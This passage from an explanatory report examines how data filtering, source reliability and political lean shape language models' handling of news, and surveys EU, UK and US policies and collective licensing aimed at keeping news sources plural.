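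Some of these gains may come from choosing text that resembles the tests. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study done at Apple, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring fraction of a web crawl, making the filter gradually stricter. They repeated this with several collections of "good" examples for the filter. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a school science test, generally rose as the filter got stricter, and rose most when the good examples came from ARC-Easy itself.

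### What strict filtering costs

The Apple researchers also measured how well each model predicted the good examples. For most collections, mild filtering helped and strict filtering hurt. With two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples less well than a model trained on the whole crawl.

The explanation lies in how the classifier scores a document. A perfectly trained classifier would give it

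score = *g* / (*g* + *w*)

where *g* is how common such documents are among the good examples and *w* is how common they are in the crawl. Suppose local news makes up 4% of both. Its score is 0.5. If explanations of school science make up 1% of the good examples and 0.01% of the crawl, they score 0.99. A strict filter will keep the explanations and drop the local news, even though the good examples contain four times as much local news.

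Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by sorting one collection of good examples into tenths by score. As the filter got stricter, models got better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The researchers consider this useful overall, because good examples that resemble the crawl are likely to be of lower quality. That is probably true of badly formatted text, but a local news report can resemble the rest of the web simply because it is ordinary prose. The researchers recommend filtering to remove bad text and advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset, which would lack diversity.

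*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* goes further and argues that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. It compares a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 50.4% and 2.1% of the text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, after many passes over it.

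The smallest filtered version contained only about 14 million tokens, though, so its models were trained repeatedly on the same tiny collection. A developer who filters the whole web still has trillions of tokens left. The researchers estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, not filtering might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual approximation, that is about 700 times the computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model once on the entire pool. Developers will therefore have reason to filter for some time.

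Neither study tested rare facts, which strict filtering seems most likely to remove. Suppose, for simplicity, that a filter keeps a random 10% of pages. If *n* pages carry a fact, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. A fact on 20 pages has an 88% chance of staying in the corpus, while a fact on one page has a 10% chance. Such a filter would keep most of the country's main news but would probably remove the depot's injury figures, which were printed in one newsletter. Fan and colleagues asked too few questions about New York Times articles to settle this.

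### Fewer falsehoods?

A model can contain more knowledge and still repeat popular errors. TruthfulQA, a test whose questions tend to draw untrue answers from models, measures this more directly than a school exam does. Gao and colleagues gave it to several versions of their 1.6-billion-parameter model. The standard version scored 35.2%. A version trained on text that had passed an extra round of selection scored 37.8%, and so did a version trained on 50% more text without that extra round.

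Each score comes from a single training run, and with about 800 questions, a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. All the text had already passed the same classifier once, so we can't infer much from the comparison about filtering a raw crawl. Still, it provides no evidence that selection improves truthfulness more than extra text does. This is unsurprising, since the GPT-3-style filter scored unreliable news outlets about the same as reliable ones.

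*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* doesn't settle the question in favor of unfiltered text either. In its experiments, large models coped with random strings and documents with shuffled words added to their training text. The shuffled documents even helped, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appear near each other. A well-written false story poses a different problem, because a model can predict it as easily as a true one. The paper accepts that false text resembling good text could do harm, but reports not finding large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

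### Learning which sources to trust

If a model can learn to discount unreliable text, developers have less need to delete it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to do this. The researchers replaced famous people's names with meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about the aliases, along with statements of who each alias stood for.

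Every statement began with one of two random strings, each representing a source. Statements from the reliable source always agreed with the questions and answers, while those from the unreliable source never did. For example, if the reliable source identified xyz as Cleopatra, the questions and answers described xyz as a queen.

In a second round of training, the model received statements about new aliases from both sources, without questions and answers to check them against. It then answered questions about these aliases better when the statement had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but statistically clear. Because the strings had no prior meaning, the model must have learned during the first round how much to rely on each source. The effect first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

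One result makes this look less like trust. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements from a source it had never encountered than on those from the reliable source. They could not explain the result.

In another variation, the researchers made the reliable source right 95% of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95% of the time. The model absorbed the reliable source's false statements more than the unreliable source's true ones. A model that learned about newspapers this way might likewise absorb a respected newspaper's rare mistake more than an accurate report in a disreputable one.

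"Reliable" in this experiment also means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could therefore mislead a model. In a country where hundreds of sites print the same ministry script, the script would look reliable and a lone dissenting report would not. The researchers used only toy datasets, so the strength of the effect in real pretraining remains uncertain.

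A real web page's address identifies its source, but developers normally strip it out. Gao and colleagues put the site's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for standard training, and matched a standard model trained on 50% more text. Its TruthfulQA score of 38.5% was the highest of the four versions, but its lead could be due to chance.

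The addresses also let a user choose which kind of source the model should resemble. The model scored 60.9% on CommonsenseQA when the prompt began with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic. The model had learned from all these sites, and what it learned from each stayed separate to some degree.

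Whether the model had learned which sites to believe is less clear. Replacing each address with a random code gave the same average score, so the benefit came from knowing which documents belonged together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to prioritise useful sources, or may have organised the material better without judging its quality.

Other experiments with labels gave mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up training while quality scores made no noticeable difference, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores helped if they were finely graded. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can hurt performance on some tasks, because a model trained with them gets worse at inferring the type of text from a short passage. A more useful experiment for developers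 would be to train one model on labelled falsehoods and another on a corpus without them, then compare how often each repeats the falsehoods.

### Judging a source while answering

When someone cites a source to a model, the model makes poor use of whatever it learned about sources in training. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a particular news site gave a different figure, and measured how much the model changed its answer. The 132 sites varied in reliability, according to expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had combined.

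These models moved further for the more reliable source 51–52% of the time, barely above chance, whereas a model highly sensitive to reliability would do so nearly always. They were slightly more sensitive to a site's popularity. Newer and larger models were better at telling whether a claim was near the truth, but no better at weighing sources.

The models could distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones to some extent. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate sites, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' ratings. Asking a model to rate the source before answering also increased the effect of reliability on its answer, though the effect remained weak. The questions concerned only numbers, and the models received claims one at a time instead of retrieving pages. Telling two of the models that the claim came from a web search made little difference.

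Stating a source's reliability helps some models. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that Gemma followed a wrong hint 1.3% of the time when the prompt described its source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% when it said 90%. Qwen3-32B followed hints from both sources at similar rates. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt said the predictor was never right, which made the prediction evidence against that answer. Telling models to ignore a source is not dependable either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers told models to ignore an unreliable source while summarising two texts, and none of the models kept it out completely. An AI company that retrieves text from the open web therefore has a better case for excluding bad sources than one that only trains on them.

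### Toxic text that made models easier to correct

In a related experiment on offensive language, deleting the bad text turned out to have a cost. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text from C4, adding different quantities of posts from 4chan. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text as it writes. An automatic rater scored the results from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic writing:

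| Correction | Trained on C4 alone | With 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic but every corrected model less toxic. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model forming a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which a correction can target without disturbing much else. Steered models became more toxic again when the share of 4chan posts rose above 10%. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) similarly found that models trained on text that had passed toxicity or quality filters were worse at recognising toxic writing.

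The same may not hold for falsehood. Toxic posts share a vocabulary and a tone, so a model can learn to recognise them, whereas a false report about armed guards may read exactly like a true one. Li and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their result extends beyond toxicity.

### Errors in answers about the news

Chatbots also make mistakes that better sources would not prevent. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. DW, the German international broadcaster, took part in the study and reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was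 seriously flawed in 31%, and 20% contained major factual errors.

*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* notes that Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. Yet in IPPR's British audit that autumn, Gemini linked to the Guardian more than to any other news outlet. The questions were different, but the contrast suggests that an assistant can link to a reputable newspaper and still attribute claims badly.

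Some answers presented opinion or satire as fact. Rating newspapers for reliability would not prevent this, because highly rated newspapers also publish columns and jokes. If a columnist at an accurate newspaper wrote that the depot's managers "might as well have hired armed guards", an assistant could falsely report that they had hired them.

The study doesn't separate errors in the sources from errors the assistants introduced, so it can't show how many errors a better list of sources would remove. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences and so had a stake in the result, although this is unlikely to explain thousands of faults across 18 countries. Their criteria came close to measuring fairness, since they included whether an answer gave enough context and distinguished fact from opinion, but the study had no comparison group of assistants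 restricted to selected sources.

The models have changed a good deal since then. EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published a newer round.

### Does training for truth make models lean left?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found a possible conflict between truthfulness and political balance. They studied reward models, which score possible answers during post-training so that the assistant learns to give high-scoring ones. Three existing reward models, trained on people's preferences, scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Because those preferences can reflect people's politics, Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models on truth alone.

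The researchers used four datasets of true and false answers: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, school science questions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of the Pythia model on each dataset, making 12 combinations. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

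Their regression also estimates the lean on each topic. Adding its overall effect to the effect for each topic gives the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones:

| Topic | Right minus left |
|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
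| Death penalty | +0.15 |

Fulay and colleagues largely ruled out the simplest explanation, **political content in the datasets**. They found political examples in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the lean remained when they removed those examples before training. Their keyword search may have missed some, but a few remaining examples would be unlikely to affect four datasets in the same way.

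The models might instead have learned a style. If false answers and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model could penalise the word and appear to penalise the right. To test this, the researchers trained a simpler program that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its results did not clearly track those of the larger models. However, the program could not have detected subtler features, such as a measured tone over a whole sentence. Rewriting every statement in several styles would be a better test.

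A third possibility is that the Pythia models had already learned the association in pretraining. Fulay and colleagues suggest that a model may learn then how politicised some issues are. In the 2026 study of open corpora, a classifier labelled more documents in Pythia's corpus, the Pile, as left-leaning than right-leaning, though such labels are imperfect. If text that sounds like an encyclopedia or a scientist more often accompanies left-leaning views in that corpus, training a model to prefer factual-sounding answers could also make it prefer those views. Larger models would have learned the association more thoroughly, which fits the finding that they leaned further left. To test this, researchers could repeat the experiment on models pretrained from scratch on corpora with different political balances.

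A real link between truth and one side's position could also account for part of the lean on climate change, but it is unlikely to explain the rest. A statement that denies human-caused climate change is false, so a truthful model should give it a low score. If such links explained the lean in general, it would be largest on topics where the dispute is about established facts. But climate change is in the middle of the table, and labor unions and the death penalty, where much of the disagreement is about values, are at the two ends.

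To settle whether truth causes the lean, researchers could have people sort the statements into checkable claims and value judgements, then have fact-checkers rate the claims without knowing which side they were written for. If truth is the cause, the lean should disappear for value judgements and for claims that are equally accurate, and reverse where the evidence favours the right, as many economists think it does on whether rent control reduces the supply of housing. This would also address the possibility that GPT-3.5, which wrote the statements, may have given the left better arguments.

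Another easy test is to reverse the labels, so that a model is trained to choose false answers. If the model still leans left, training for truth did not cause the lean.

Until researchers run such tests, a left lean in a truthful model doesn't prove that the model is biased or that the left is right. Forcing the scores to be equal on every topic could make a model less truthful about climate change, but leaving them unequal on unions could teach an assistant to favour the sorters over the managers, even though a set of science questions provides no evidence about who deserves to win a strike.

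Preferring one political statement to another is also different from describing a dispute fairly. An assistant could favour the union and still report both sides' strongest points, or it could favour neither side and leave out the injuries. To test fairness, researchers could train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, ask each to summarise the two accurate reports of the strike, and record which facts and speakers from each report appear in the summaries.

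## Rules and proposals for plural sources

Suppose the reporter at the depot gate works for a regional newspaper that has no AI deal. A national newspaper with such a deal rewrites her story in 250 words. It keeps the 84 injuries, drops the sorter whose rent has outpaced her wages, and adds a quotation from the operations director. When people ask a chatbot about the strike, its search engine ranks the national version first, and the chatbot summarises and links to it. Users learn about the injuries but miss most of the regional newspaper's framing, and that newspaper gets no credit, readers or money.

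Governments, publishers and campaigners have produced several instruments that might change this outcome. They differ in what they could affect and in their legal force:

| Instrument | What it could change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | What outsiders know about a corpus | Law since August 2025; models already on sale then have until August 2027 |
| IPPR's source labels | What the user sees | A think tank's proposal |
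| UK requirements for Google | Google's training, retrieval, ranking and links | Imposed in June 2026; Google is still phasing in some controls |
| EU and UK media merger tests | Who may buy a news company | Law; extending the UK test to online intermediaries is only a recommendation |
| Collective licensing | Who gets paid | Voluntary contracts |
| US order on ideological neutrality | Which models federal agencies buy | In force for federal purchases |

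None of them obliges an assistant to draw on a minimum number of publishers.

### What the EU makes developers disclose

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. The Commission's template, published in July 2025, determines how much a summary reveals.

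A company has to list the top 10% of web domains that its own crawlers collected text from, ranked by how much they collected from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. These lists could cover most of the scraped text, since 1% of domains supplied 75% of the documents in the open copy of WebText. Most websites are tiny, so a regional newspaper with twenty years of articles online would probably be listed and could then prove that the company had scraped it.

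But the company doesn't have to disclose how much text came from each domain, so nobody can calculate concentration from the list. For ten newspapers, the index would be 1,000 if each supplied the same amount of text, but close to 10,000 if one supplied nearly all of it.

The template also requires less detail about text from other sources. A company that uses a large public dataset such as Common Crawl has to name the dataset but doesn't have to break it down by domain. For licensed text, the company must disclose that it has agreements and what type of content they cover, but it can leave out the publishers' names. A company could therefore train a model on the regional newspaper through Common Crawl and on the national one under licence without naming either in its summary.

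Quality filters are mostly missing from the summary too. The company has to describe how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, but it can omit the classifier it used to select well-written pages. Gururangan and colleagues could rebuild the GPT-3 filter because OpenAI had described it in a research paper; a summary like this would not have been enough. The summary also covers only training content, so it does not show which version of the strike report a chatbot retrieves.

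### Labels on answers

IPPR wants standardised "nutrition labels" on AI news, so that people can see where an answer comes from and what shaped it. Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* reports that OpenAI responded that its products already highlight sources and link to publishers.

A label could show users what a link can't, such as whether the AI company pays the outlet or which major outlets have blocked the company. British users of ChatGPT would have had good reason to want to know that the BBC was missing. A label could also show the number of newsrooms instead of the number of links, so that three rewrites of one report appeared as a single source.

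In the regional newspaper's case, the label would name the national newspaper. To name the original source as well, the assistant would have to trace the story back to it. That is easy if the national newspaper credited its source and difficult if it didn't, and a rule for AI companies doesn't oblige newspapers to credit each other.

Many users might ignore the labels. In Yang's comparisons, neither the politics nor the quality of the cited outlets affected which answer people preferred. Labels in a standard format would still help researchers, who now depend on small audits or on citation counts from marketing companies.

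### Britain's requirements for Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose special rules on Google because in October 2025 it designated the company as having "strategic market status" in search. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (June 3, 2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI Overviews and AI Mode without losing their place in ordinary results. Publishers can do this for a single page or a whole section of a site. They can also keep their text out of training, including fine-tuning, though Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned.

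Google argued that page-level controls would force it to crawl sites repeatedly. The CMA found no evidence of this and noted that Google already offers similar controls for other purposes. Google needs until early March 2027, nine months, to introduce them, but expected to launch some of the other controls in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*. The requirement protects publishers from any country, but only in answers shown to users in Britain. Google will nevertheless offer the controls worldwide, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*.

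Publishers complained about a large exception that lets Google take an opted-out site's pages from an open dataset, even though it can't pay another company to crawl that site. The CMA replied that such datasets are available to anyone. That is true, but a publisher that wants to keep its text from Google then also has to keep it out of every open dataset.

The CMA expects the opt-outs to strengthen publishers' position when they negotiate deals with Google. Some publishers doubted this because AI Overviews are now so prominent that publishers feel unable to opt out. They asked for rules on payment. The CMA set none, but promised to bring forward further measures if needed.

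If the regional newspaper opted out, it would put no pressure on Google, which hardly uses its page, and the national rewrite would become the only version available. The national newspaper gains some bargaining power from being able to opt out because Google does use its text.

Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately. The CMA's draft guidance referred to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google warned that this might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links, and the CMA dropped the phrase, accepting that such contributions are hard to identify. The final rule mentions "source diversity" only as a factor for Google to take into account when crediting sources, alongside design aesthetics and users' experience. It doesn't require Google to consult more publishers. In the strike example, Google would comply by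 linking to the national newspaper's page, because that is the page it used.

Google has to tell publishers how often its AI features show their pages and how often people click on them, separately from the figures for search as a whole. If the figures were near zero for a story that the regional newspaper broke, the newspaper could use them to support a complaint about ranking. Many publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA didn't require them.

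The second requirement matters more for such a complaint. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on June 17, obliges Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. This should make it harder for Google to rank a paying partner higher. But a site's popularity is also an objective criterion, and using it would favour the national rewrite. Google could instead favour the newsroom that published a story first, which is equally objective and would help the regional newspaper more than any opt-out.

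The think tank interface argues that competition policy is the best route in both the UK and the EU, with digital regulation as a secondary one. The British measures partly support that view, since they are specific and binding, and the CMA didn't have to judge anyone's viewpoint to write them. But they cover only Google, and any gain in plurality is a by-product of fairer dealing between Google and publishers.

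### Merger tests that assistants mostly escape

Laws on media ownership address plurality directly. *The future of news*, a 2024 report by the House of Lords communications committee, found the British rules poorly suited to this market. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a duty to maintain a sufficient plurality of television and radio providers, but its rules focus on print and broadcasting. The committee worried that smaller outlets without AI deals would struggle to reach people, and that larger outlets would come to depend on a few AI companies, which might even buy them.

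At the time, the government planned to extend its merger rules to online news publications but not to aggregators and other intermediaries, partly because of how many firms the rules could cover. The Lords committee called the exclusion "oddly short sighted" and said the rules could apply to only the largest intermediaries. In 2025 the government extended the rules to online publications but not to intermediaries.

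Since August 8, 2025, Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act has required EU countries to assess mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism. Countries must consider the effect on public opinion and on the diversity of media available, taking the online environment into account. The rule covers mergers that involve a media company or an online platform that gives access to media content.

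A chatbot probably does not count as such a platform. The Act uses the definition in the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform stores information at a user's request and spreads it to the public. An assistant that writes private answers fits that definition poorly, although a court might decide differently about a product that combines a chatbot with other services. The test would still apply if an AI company bought a newspaper, because the newspaper is a media company.

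A more basic limitation is that both laws apply only when companies merge. They do not cover an assistant that becomes a country's main source of news by attracting users, or a licensing deal that gives neither company control of the other. In Carragher's extreme case, AI Overviews raised American concentration more than the Paramount merger did, but a merger test would examine only the merger.

Neither law would help the regional newspaper unless somebody tried to buy it. If the national newspaper's owner made an offer, an authority could ask whether the town would lose a separate account of local events, but not whether chatbots were already answering without using the regional newspaper's reporting.

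### Dividing a collective fee

The Reuters Institute says that a news publisher negotiating alone will always be at a disadvantage against far richer AI companies. Collective licensing lets many publishers sell access together, as songwriters have long done. The News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which members assign their rights to an organisation that grants licences and distributes the royalties, often according to actual use.

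The Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit previously called the RSL Collective, launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Its first licensee is Yahoo Scout, which uses AI to answer questions, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that publishers pay nothing to join, can leave after a month and can still make their own deals, and that the collective keeps part of the royalties to cover its costs.

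*Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee that depends on revenue. Neither side has disclosed the amount. The collective divides the money according to how much of a publisher's content Scout uses and whether it credits the publisher. For example, using an article to check a fact might earn less than displaying detailed election results and crediting the Associated Press (Guaglione, excerpted in Nieman Lab by Deck, 2026).

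To see how this affects small outlets, suppose the collective has $1 million to distribute among 3,000 members. Suppose also that the 20 most-used members account for 67% of use, about the share of OpenAI's news citations that went to its top 20 outlets in Yang's data. Canada's publishing collective offers a contrasting rule. Access Copyright's *Publisher Hub* explains that it sets aside 15% of distributable revenue, along with royalties that it can't link to particular works, to reward publishers for adding to the stock of works it can license. For simplicity, the last column below divides 15% equally among all members and the rest by use:

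| Member | All money divided by use | 15% shared equally, the rest by use |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 20 most used, on average | $33,500 | $28,525 |
| Each of the other 2,980, on average | $111 | $144 |
| A member that Scout never uses | $0 | $50 |

Dividing payments by use therefore mainly rewards the outlets that assistants already cite. A small publisher is still better off than before, because few AI companies would negotiate a separate contract over $111. Veseling reported that John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, told a webinar that most publishers' compensation was "effectively zero".

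The blanket fee may also encourage Yahoo to use more sources. If the fee doesn't rise when Scout uses another member's article, Yahoo has no financial reason to avoid any of the 3,000. Meta has a similar incentive under its flat-fee contracts, but only among the few publishers it has signed.

Yahoo doesn't fully control which sources Scout finds, though. Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026) reports that Scout combines Yahoo's content with pages from the open web, which it finds through Microsoft Bing. If Bing ranks the national newspaper above the regional one, the national newspaper will collect the royalty, even if both are members.

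The collective could correct this by passing part of the payment for a rewrite to any newsroom credited in it. But this would give national newspapers a reason to stop crediting others, unless the collective also required them to name their sources. The rule could also be hard to pass. Digiday reported before the launch that publishers sit on the steering committee, and the large ones would be voting to reduce their own income.

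It might help if the government required fair payment and collective deals that include a wide range of publishers, as IPPR proposes. According to the Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?*, IPPR also recommends a licensing taskforce with an independent chair and representatives of local news. Those representatives could argue for a rule on rewrites.

### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

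On July 23, 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires it to be neutral and nonpartisan, and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put both principles into their contracts.

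The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else, although a company that sells the same model to everybody might change it for everybody. It also doesn't specify what a model must train on or retrieve. If a federal official asked a compliant model about the depot strike, the model could summarise the national rewrite accurately and without taking sides, but the summary would still leave out the sorter and the regional newspaper's name.

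The main objection is that a state that polices viewpoint ends up judging reliability. To enforce the second principle, an official must decide whether a statement is fact or dogma, and the government often has a stake in the answer. If an answer began with the depot's 84 injuries, an official who thought that number normal for a depot that size might call the answer pro-union, while a safety inspector might call it good reporting. The order makes this worse because the only dogma it names is one its authors oppose. The FTC's settlements with advertising agencies raise the same problem, since they classify views about journalistic standards as political.

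The objection also applies to well-meaning proposals. The think tank interface wants AI companies to be legally accountable for the quality of their news output, but someone would have to define quality. IPPR's proposal for a publicly funded AI news service led by the BBC would not involve policing AI companies' answers, but the BBC would still have to choose the service's sources.

Defenders of the American order can reply that a government is entitled to choose its own tools, and that taxpayers shouldn't fund partisan ones. The order also lets developers build in ideological judgements if users ask for them or can readily see them. A company can show compliance by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results.

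Disclosure is the best answer to the objection. When a company publishes a list of its sources, a union and an employers' federation can both read it and reach opposite conclusions. The state needs only the power to check that the list is accurate and complete, which is much narrower than the power to decide which sources deserve trust.

Disclosure rules aren't entirely neutral, because somebody chooses what companies must reveal. The EU's template covers copyright opt-outs but not quality filters, so it is more useful to rightsholders than to people studying viewpoints. Governments can also misuse what companies disclose. The FTC demanded the names of NewsGuard's customers, and a public record of which AI companies use which ratings would have made that demand unnecessary.

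The Lords committee suggested that if the information is commercially sensitive, vetted researchers, the government or a regulatory unit could inspect it as an "honest broker". Vetted researchers would be the safest choice, as long as the government doesn't vet them.
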